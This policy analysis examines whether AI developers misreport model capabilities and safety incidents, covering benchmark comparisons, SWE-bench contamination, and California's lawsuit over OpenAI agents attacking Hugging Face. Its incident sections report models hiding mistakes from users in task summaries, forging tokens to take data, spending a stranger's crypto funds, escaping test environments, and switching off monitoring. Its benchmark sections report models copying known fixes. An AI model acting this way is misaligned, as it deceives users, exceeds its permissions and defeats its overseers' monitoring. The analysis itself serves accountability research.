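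That is a reasonable argument for publishing 99.9%, but not for comparing it with another model's score from the Standard harness. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but the table did not include the 62.7%.

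Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, as the technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness, an improvement of about 55 points. The table showed an improvement of 92 points because it used Astra's 99.9% score from a different harness, which added the other 37. Anthropic's Opus 5 might also have scored much higher with another harness. TNW, which had itself repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without a caveat, reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

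ARC Prize treats the Standard results as the "apples-to-apples comparison across providers" and the Provider Adapter results as a measure of how well a model performs with features its own developer designed. It now publishes both, clearly labelled. It declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

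Both scores can therefore be accurate even if OpenAI's summary is disputable. OpenAI knew from its July experiment that the harness mattered a great deal, so it could have foreseen the problem with an uneven comparison. But it disclosed the harness and had publicly defended the settings before the launch. The table exaggerated Astra's lead, but this is weaker evidence of strategic misreporting than an undisclosed switch would have been.

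### Numbers that changed after the launch

OpenAI also revised several other scores in the announcement. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes false claims, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, changed from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%.

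Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that Astra's system card gave almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the conditions, and that it had changed them to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on benchmarks, said that last-minute changes before a launch were common.

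The revisions are weak evidence of strategic misreporting. Some helped Astra, but others raised rival models' scores on a medical benchmark, and the most striking changes did not last. Even the increase in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% at launch, may only reflect a change in which effort level was reported. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best score at any effort level. Chen suggested that companies explain what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would let readers check explanations like this one.

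### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

A developer can also publish evidence that its own scores are unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software, which a model must fix without seeing the tests used to judge its answer. OpenAI introduced it in 2024, and developers widely used it to advertise their models' coding ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the scores.

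Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Such flaws make models look worse than they are. For example, one test rejected any solution without a function of a particular name, although the instructions never mentioned it.

OpenAI also found contamination, where models' training data had included test questions or answers, which inflates their scores. It used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or exact details of the problems, and Google's model could do so when given only a task's identification number.

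GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it succeeded only because it had seen the answers, contamination added about six percentage points to its score. The true effect is unknown, because a model might sometimes guess what a badly written test requires. Contamination also doesn't show that a developer meant to cheat, because the bugs and their fixes are public and developers train on large amounts of public code. But once a developer knows about the problem, it can no longer present the score as a clean measure of ability.

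OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests reject correct answers, while others accept incomplete ones. A human-supervised automated review identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249.

The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the benchmark has only 531 sound tasks by the lower count of broken ones, and 482 by the higher. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher, and these passes are weak evidence of whether it can fix software.

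A model may also find the answer while taking the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved tasks in the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the software's past versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because models were copying solutions. In such cases a developer can overstate its model's ability without realising it.

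OpenAI's audits weakened evidence it had used to promote its own models, which makes them more credible than criticism of a rival. But OpenAI may have lost little by publishing them. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark now left little room to show improvement. Broken tests gave OpenAI an explanation for the slowdown, and the findings also applied to its competitors. Independent reviewers have reached a similar view, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* rates the benchmark "Flawed".

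### Penalties for false claims about AI

American regulators have acted against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, usually over simpler claims than benchmark scores. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which it accused of claiming to use AI in ways they did not. They paid $400,000 in total without admitting or denying the findings.

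In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation over its claims about an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

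None of these companies was a frontier developer. Nate was privately owned, so being unlisted does not by itself exempt a company from securities law. A more important difference may be that investigators could establish whether a person or a computer had completed an order. A benchmark score can be accurate under the conditions in its footnote, so a claim based on it is much harder to prove false.

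### Proven and suspected cases

Nobody has checked a random sample of developers' capability claims, so we don't know how often they are false, whereas researchers in Gujarat measured the rate of false reports there. Misleading comparisons and contaminated tests are well documented, but evidence of intent is rare. The Llama 4 dispute is the clearest case here, though Meta denies wrongdoing.

Other cases of possible overstatement rest mainly on suspicion. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, to keep this secret until the announcement. Readers therefore lacked a reason to be cautious about the score, but the funding does not prove that OpenAI trained its model on the questions.

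Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, accuses OpenAI of gaming SWE-bench Verified with an earlier model, o1. Another researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, had run the test and got much lower scores than OpenAI reported. Reiter concedes that OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justified, so this dispute is also about the test conditions and doesn't prove that the reported result was false.

Some errors look careless. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its launch video included badly drawn charts. One gave the wrong figure for how often the model deceived users in coding tasks, although the bar was the right height. PC Gamer wrote that the correction suggested the error was just a mistake.

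Outsiders have also confirmed some claims. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reproduced OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's coding software. This supports the accuracy of OpenAI's figures, though OpenAI's later audit gives reason to doubt how well they measure the model's ability.

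## Do AI developers understate dangers and incidents?

An AI developer that exaggerates what its models can do may still play down what they have done wrong, because reporting that it lost control of its software is more likely to prompt an investigation than to attract customers. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, which began publishing incident reports under a new policy in September 2026 and was sued by California two months later. The larger body of evidence does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is worse than other developers.

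### Eighty incidents or 27?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a series of similar events. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers count the same kind of incident, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them.

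It is not clear that AI developers understate dangers and incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", but OpenAI reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent could mean anything from a break-in at another company to an agent reaching the internet against instructions and doing no harm there.

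OpenAI's public reports cover misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol inserted instructions into its task summaries to hide mistakes from users. This is misalignment but hardly a loss of control. If the 27 include cases like this, the public had heard about fewer than a third of the losses of control.

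The number of incidents also depends on the unit of counting. One OpenAI report covers two evaluations in which a model obtained data from the same organisation without permission, which makes two incidents if counted by test run or one if counted by report. Everyone counts the attack on Hugging Face as a single incident, although about 700 agents took part.

A backlog may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI published six reports on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its reporting page listed 19 incidents by mid-October (Financiarul, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată*), and the state's count was 27 by mid-November. If these figures are comparable, OpenAI added eight in the last month, and at that rate it would need over six months to publish the other 53. Even with a real backlog, OpenAI could benefit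 from choosing which reports to finish first.

OpenAI has said that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so it never presented them as a complete list, and it is hard to call the public number false. But Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that when OpenAI announced the policy, it also promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Anyone who relied on that promise would have expected OpenAI to disclose more than a third of the cases.

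OpenAI gave the larger number to Bonta's office, which could punish it. The office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, and misleading an investigator is riskier than leaving an incident off a website. In the earlier model's terms, the confidential report carried both a higher chance of being checked and a higher penalty for misreporting.

Despite the admission, the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputes this, telling the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and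 transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This does not explain the gap between 80 and 27, but the suit could give OpenAI's competitors a reason to publish fewer voluntary reports, since such reports may become evidence against the company that publishes them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

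No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations. The state has brought two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could make the total far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests its models.

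### Months to discover and months to disclose

On 15 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June. It had rated two of them critical, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The dates for three of the four come from The Paypers and from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026).

| What the model did | When | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI published it |
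|---|---|---|---|
| Forged access tokens and took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website (critical) | 17 June | 13 August | 15 October |
| Used exposed credentials to enter a research organisation's internal systems (critical) | June | 13 August | 15 October |
| Paid network fees in test tokens from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | 25 September | 15 October |

OpenAI took 57 days to discover that a model had taken the hospital data and 91 days to discover the use of the wallet. It found the two critical incidents by rerunning its monitoring system on old training records, which contained evidence that nobody had noticed.

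The models made the evidence harder to notice. The one that took the hospital data did not explain in its final answer how it had obtained them, and the one that used the wallet did not mention whose funds had paid the fees. OpenAI had relied on another AI model to check the hospital task, and that model marked some answers correct and did not consistently flag the break-in. In early October, the company also reported that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A developer cannot report what its monitors miss, so the slow discoveries look more like ignorance than strategic misreporting.

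Such ignorance may also make incidents more common. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested in September that automatic graders had failed to detect cheating by OpenAI's agents and had rewarded it, which would teach the agents to cheat again. This explanation of the Hugging Face attack has not been established.

OpenAI knew about the two critical incidents by 13 August, so ignorance cannot explain the delay after that date. It took another 63 days to publish them, compared with 20 days for the less serious wallet case. On 16 September, 34 days after learning of the two incidents, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six other reports but left both incidents out.

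OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait. Describing a security hole before the owner has closed it can help other attackers, and the most serious incidents probably take longest to investigate. OpenAI says it notified the affected organisations. But it could have announced in September, without naming anyone, that it was still investigating two critical incidents. Because it did not, this delay is the most suspicious in the table, although three incidents are too few to establish a pattern and the dates do not show why OpenAI waited.

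An incident that OpenAI rates "critical" is not necessarily a critical safety incident under California law. If the two June cases had met the legal definition, OpenAI would have had to report them to the state by 28 August. Like the July attack, they probably fell outside the definition because there were no known injuries. If OpenAI did file a confidential report with the state, the public would not necessarily know.

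In another example, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. In the case of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. A company can reasonably delay public disclosure until a website is repaired, but that does not justify a delay in telling the website's owner, who has to make the repair.

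OpenAI may now be disclosing incidents faster. By mid-October its page included an incident from 6 October, and the company says its monitoring now covers all traffic. However, any October incident public by mid-October must have been disclosed quickly, and slower cases from the same month would not yet have appeared. We need several more months of data to tell whether the delays have shortened.

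Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Those cases are more worrying because the public might never have learned of the incidents without the researchers. But a company may already have been investigating an incident when someone else announced it.

### Did OpenAI know that its oversight was weak?

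California also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped the test environment.

OpenAI claims it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This suggests that it carelessly missed the signs, rather than ignored them and gave assurances it knew, or could easily have learned, were wrong. But NPR reports that OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The researchers' view would have given OpenAI good reason to doubt its assurances if they had raised it before the company made them, but not if they reached it only after the attack.

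The people who wrote the public statements may not have known what the researchers knew, which would make this disorder inside a large company. Internal messages could settle the question if the state obtains them. This charge comes closest of any in the lawsuit to strategic misreporting as defined here, because it rests on a comparison between what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, and doesn't depend on how incidents are counted. Both this charge and the state's claim that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety remain allegations.

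Accurate wording can also give the wrong impression. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily conclude that the agents had not accessed anyone's data.

### A promise with two readings

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety framework, which would violate California's SB 53. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and had chosen to treat it as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that, under the framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place.

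OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that this model could not.

The argument therefore depended on an assessment that OpenAI had made partly by judgement, under a rule it had written and was now interpreting. A company in that position will naturally prefer the interpretation that lets it release its product. But OpenAI stated its interpretation openly, so outsiders could see what it had done and object. The dispute shows that a vague framework is hard to enforce, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

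The Midas Project made another claim of this kind in September 2026. Neither claim is an official finding. In his November complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, but he does so as part of a case about unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Tests on only one version of the model

A developer can publish a genuine safety result and still leave readers unable to judge the risk. Developers usually add safeguards before releasing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or using a separate filter to block them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that results from only before or only after this step can mislead. The paper found that leading developers rarely tested models both with and without the safeguards.

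Suppose that, without safeguards, one model gives useful help with 60 out of 100 requests about biological weapons and another with 3. After the developers add safeguards, each model helps with 2. If the developers publish only the results with safeguards, the models look equally safe. But a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and the first model would then be dangerous, while the second would be nearly useless to him.

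If the developers published only the earlier results, the first model would look 20 times as dangerous as the second, even though ordinary customers would get equally little help from either. Readers also couldn't tell how well the safeguards worked. They need both numbers, and preferably a third from testers who try to get around the safeguards.

The version without safeguards matters even if nobody steals it. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while it trains and experiments with its models, and this is how it was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Readers would have learned little about that danger from a result for the finished product.

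A developer may publish an incomplete report for innocent reasons. A full set of tests takes time, and detailed results about biological weapons could help someone build one. A developer might also misread its own result, because a model that refuses every question on a test scores zero whether or not it knows the answers. To show that an omission was strategic, an outsider would need evidence that the company had run both tests and published only the more reassuring one. Bowen and colleagues show that the omission is common, but they do not establish whether it is deliberate.

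### Transparency scores and countries

Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people used their models after release.

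The researchers changed some of the questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall in scores does not prove that the same companies became that much more secretive. The index also measures whether a company discloses information but not whether the information is true, so a developer that made up a figure for its energy use could score higher than one that admitted not measuring it.

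The index allows a rough comparison between countries. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26, and France's Mistral scored 18. All three scored below OpenAI but above xAI. American companies ranged from the bottom of the index to the top, a spread of 81 points. That spread and Mistral's position below both Chinese companies suggest that political openness does not determine how much AI companies disclose.

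Two Chinese companies and one French one are too few to support a firm conclusion either way. Companies also differ in their customers, their size and whether they let people download their models. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand detailed documentation before they buy. The index covers only public information, so it misses whatever companies tell governments in confidence. No study yet isolates the effect of political openness on AI developers' honesty.

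Incident reports are an even worse basis for comparison, because counting them could make the more open country look more dangerous. The public knows about OpenAI's failures partly because Hugging Face announced the attack, independent researchers looked for others, and a state official could demand answers and sue. A developer in a country where outsiders cannot do these things might have just as many incidents but far fewer public ones.

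### Why announce a danger?

Developers sometimes report a danger before they have established that it exists. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as high-risk for biology without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex was also a precaution.

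An honest, cautious developer can issue many such warnings that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Wrongly calling the model safe would do society 100 units of harm, and wrongly calling it dangerous would do 10, through delays and needless restrictions. The expected harm is 20 from calling it safe and 8 from calling it dangerous, so a responsible developer calls it dangerous. If it does this for 100 similar models, about 80 of the warnings will be wrong, but none of them is a misreport as long as the developer admits that it is unsure.

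A less flattering explanation for these warnings is publicity. A warning that a model might help hackers can work as an advertisement, because it suggests that the model could also help a company defend itself or write better software. Critics suspected that the warnings about GPT-2 served this purpose. The explanation is more convincing when the developer gives up little by issuing a warning. Withholding a product, or paying for extra security and accepting that safeguards will annoy some customers, is a large sacrifice to make for attention. But such sacrifices do not rule publicity out, since a company can be sincerely cautious and still welcome the attention.

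The developer's incentive also depends on what it is reporting. It may impress investors by saying that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it looks careless if it says that it failed to contain the model. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and a "warning shot" for the world. Bonta objects that such statements evoked science-fiction fantasies about rogue AI, when the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

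Each description suits the side that gives it, since the state needs to convince a court that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Both can be true, because an exceptionally capable model can escape from a badly built test environment. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed its controls and compromised some of its own infrastructure, and it promised stronger safeguards. Still, a developer that reports at length on its model's abilities and only briefly on its own mistakes can overstate the danger from the abilities and understate the danger from the mistakes.

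### What an investigator could find

Ezell and Bucknall warn about preventing, concealing and distorting information, and each practice leaves different evidence. A company that conceals an incident still has a record of it, which a subpoena can uncover. The 53 incidents missing from OpenAI's public count would count as concealed if they are comparable to the 27 it disclosed and OpenAI held them back for its own benefit, not because it was still investigating them. The same is true of the two critical incidents it left out in September.

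When a developer distorts information, its public statements conflict with what it knows privately. California's charge about OpenAI's assurances of constant oversight would be an example if the state can prove it. Another would be a safety report that included only reassuring results when the developer also had worrying ones.

Prevention is the hardest to detect, because a company that never looked has no findings to hand over. OpenAI's weak monitoring before July kept it from knowing what its agents were doing, but also allowed them to attack Hugging Face, use up goodwill and compromise OpenAI's own systems. A company that wanted only to avoid bad news would not have left itself open to this much damage. Haste and overconfidence explain the weak monitoring at least as well as a wish not to know. They are weaker excuses now that OpenAI knows what its old records contained, and would be weaker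 still for any developer that has read about OpenAI's experience and decides not to check its own records.

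## Which reporting rules would make truthful reporting pay?

A developer that searches its old records and finds that a model broke into somebody's computer has to decide whether to tell anyone. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a person who has caused harm will admit it. He confesses if the penalty for doing so is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities would otherwise catch him. A company that confesses also pays in other ways, such as lost customers and legal fees. It therefore reports when:

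r + c ≤ ps

Here r is the reduced fine for reporting, c is the other costs of disclosure, p is the chance of discovery and s is the full fine.

Suppose the chance of discovery is 20% and a developer that reports pays no fine. The American state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000 and deters hiding only if disclosure costs no more than that. The EU's cap is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion. The maximum expected fine is then $240 million, which deters hiding as long as disclosure costs no more than that.

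Reputational damage and civil suits add to the cost of both reporting and hiding. Suppose they cost the developer $50 million if it reports the incident and $150 million if it is caught hiding it. Under the state fine, hiding then costs 0.2 × (1 + 150) = $30.2 million on average, so the developer stays silent. It would report only if the chance of discovery were at least about a third. Under the EU maximum fine, hiding costs $270 million on average, so the developer reports. Real fines are usually below the maximum, so the EU rule would usually deter hiding less than this figure suggests.

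Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people don't confess even where the law rewards it. The reduction in the penalty may be too small, people may not realise what they have done or how severe the penalty is, and some know that the authorities are unlikely to catch them.

### Discounts for prompt reports

Waiving the fine for every developer that reports would leave very little penalty for carelessness. Kaplow and Shavell instead set the reduced penalty for reporting equal to the penalty the offender could expect if he kept quiet, so he has no reason to hide and as much reason to be careful as before. In the example with the EU maximum, hiding costs $270 million on average and disclosure costs $50 million, so the authority could still fine a developer that reports promptly up to $220 million.

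The discount should shrink as the authority's own evidence grows. A developer that reports a break-in before the victim notices it deserves a larger discount than one that reports it after the victim has announced it. Early reports also help limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time for others to contain it.

A discount may tempt developers to confess to something less serious than what happened. Kaplow and Shavell show that to prevent this, the expected penalty for lying must be at least as large as the saving from a false confession. Suppose developers who report promptly pay $60 million for a serious incident and nothing for a minor one. If the penalty for passing off a serious incident as minor is $1.2 billion, the authority has to check at least 5% of the reports of minor incidents. If the penalty is $1 million, even checking all of them would not be enough.

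Lawsuits may discourage reports more than fines do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests safe harbours that protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports, as some environmental and financial laws do. California's suit against OpenAI shows why developers might want this protection. But a broad safe harbour could leave the victim of a break-in without compensation. It seems fairer to reduce the regulator's fines without limiting victims' claims, even though some developers will still prefer not to report.

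All this is theory, and nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to such a discount.

### Making developers look

A heavier fine for hiding what a developer knows also gives the developer a stronger reason not to find out. Suppose a test of whether a model can evade its developer's control costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of a bad result, which would cost $20 million in delays. Testing then costs the developer 2 + 0.3 × 20 = $8 million on average. If the law requires the test, a regulator can see at once that the result is missing, so a developer that skips the test is almost certain to be caught. But a $1 million fine would still cost it less than the $8 million average cost of testing. The law could instead forbid the developer to release the model until it files the result. That ban wouldn't affect models the developer uses only internally, so for those the fine has to be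 larger.

The duty should also cover what models do during training and testing. OpenAI found two of its most serious incidents by running its monitoring system on old records, and a rule could require every developer to repeat such a search whenever its monitoring improves. OpenAI, the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, proposed in August that the law cover models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

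OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, even if nobody is injured. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but not obviously an agent switching off its developer's own monitoring, which outsiders are much less likely to notice.

The main objection to minimum tests is that they go out of date, so Arnold and Llerena want to give an agency limited power to update the reporting requirements. The agency would have to specify what the developer must test and how hard it must try, because a weak attempt to get dangerous help from a model will make the model look safe.

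A reporting rule also has to require evidence that answers the question it was written to address. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between the aims of laws on training data and the disclosures they require. California requires developers to publish summaries of their datasets. A person can learn from a summary that a dataset contains personal information, but not whether it contains hers. Similarly, an official can't determine from a general description of a developer's safety tests whether a model is safe to run with internet access.

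For dangerous capabilities, officials need test results both with and without the model's safeguards, as researchers at FAR.AI recommended. Requiring both would stop developers from publishing only the more reassuring result. Developers might then test the unprotected version half-heartedly, so someone other than the developer should repeat at least some of those tests. A developer could also file its list of planned tests in advance, which would make it harder to run ten tests and report only the best result. Where details could help someone build a weapon, the public version of the report can give a broad score and omit the method.

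A minimum duty protects only the tests on its list, so stricter reporting duties may still discourage other research. A researcher who expects every strange result to set off an investigation may stop exploring. Rules could require urgent reports only for events with effects outside the test, such as a break-in or a loss of control. Developers could summarise exploratory results later, with no penalty for the results themselves.

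### When reports fall due

A developer that must file a report whenever it releases a model has a reason to rush the assessment, and can postpone the report by keeping the model for its own use. Periodic reports avoid both problems. Arnold and Llerena note that METR and other evaluation organisations favour periodic reports, partly because such reports save time.

A developer that knows the reporting date can make itself look good on that date, just as American polluters pollute less on days when the air monitor is running. Each report should therefore cover the most capable model and the worst incident of the whole period, including models the developer has since retired. A large jump in capability should trigger an extra report, because AI can advance a lot in three months.

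Developers cannot wait for the next periodic report to disclose an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest that they send a simple notice first and a thorough report once they have dealt with the problem, to avoid distracting staff during an emergency.

Requiring reports of every small incident would waste effort, and Kaplow and Shavell's model gives a rough test of which ones to require. A confession saves the authority the cost of an inspection it would have made with probability p, but adds the cost of processing a case it would have missed with probability 1 − p. Suppose p is 20%. If an inspection costs $2 million and a report costs $100,000 to process, reporting saves an average of $400,000 in inspections and adds $80,000 in processing. For a minor matter that costs $100,000 to inspect and $50,000 to process, it saves $20,000 and adds $40,000, so the authority would do better to ask only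 for a count of such matters. The calculation leaves out what officials learn from near misses, which may justify requiring more reports.

### Would gradual duties stop bunching?

Lawmakers could phase in a developer's duties instead of starting most of them at a single threshold. Under the earlier model of bunching, this would have a surprising result.

With one threshold, 200 companies in that model understated their size by a total of 200 units to escape duties that would have cost each of them 6. If the same duties are phased in evenly over a ten-unit range of sizes that contains about 1,000 companies, each extra unit of reported size costs a company 0.6. With k + qf still at 3, each company understates its size by 0.6/3 = 0.2 units, so the total is again 200 units.

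| | One threshold | Duties phased in over ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that understate | 200 | About 1,000 |
| Average understatement | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total understatement | 200 | 200 |
| Total cost of the duties that companies escape | 1,200 | About 120 |

Gradual duties make dishonesty much less useful, though they do not make reports more honest overall. A small lie lets a company avoid only a small part of its duties, whereas with a threshold it could avoid all of them. Gradual duties also make misreporting harder to detect, because reports no longer cluster just below a threshold.

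The frontier AI industry has a handful of large companies rather than hundreds, so the numbers are only a guide. A smooth scale would also be complicated to write and enforce, so a few steps are more practical. Revenue is easier to check than computing power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 applied its heavier duties from $100 million in revenue. The final law raised that to $500 million. Lawmakers could use both thresholds, requiring incident reports and basic tests from the lower one and yearly audits from the higher one.

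### What should be public?

Public reports are most useful when readers can act on or check them. Customers need to know how a model performed and what its safeguards failed to stop. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts and employees of OpenAI and its competitors used the public facts to work out what else OpenAI needed to explain. Arnold and Llerena think the investigation will go substantially better as a result.

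In confidential reports, developers can disclose more about unrepaired security holes, biological tests, unreleased models and embarrassing near misses. Kolt and colleagues propose that only government receive details of how developers build their models. Information on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute reports of their own. This gives developers a reason to take part, since they can learn from one another's mistakes. Removing company names from the reports would protect reputations, although readers may be able to guess the company because there are so few developers.

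Officials must also be able to use what they receive. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a central office that would collect evidence of dangerous capabilities and pass it to the agencies that can prepare for them, before the public finds out. They warn that vague definitions can lead some companies to swamp the office by reporting everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back because they are unsure that the law protects what they submit.

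A regulator can compare a developer's public and confidential reports to discourage it from telling the public one thing and officials another. Every public safety claim could refer to a numbered record in the confidential file, and the developer could publish a count that accounts for every incident. If a developer had told officials about 80 incidents, its public page might list 27 and state that 40 more were under investigation and 13 were withheld for security reasons. (The 80 and the 27 come from the OpenAI case, and the other two figures are hypothetical.) The count would show readers how many incidents were left out without revealing anything dangerous.

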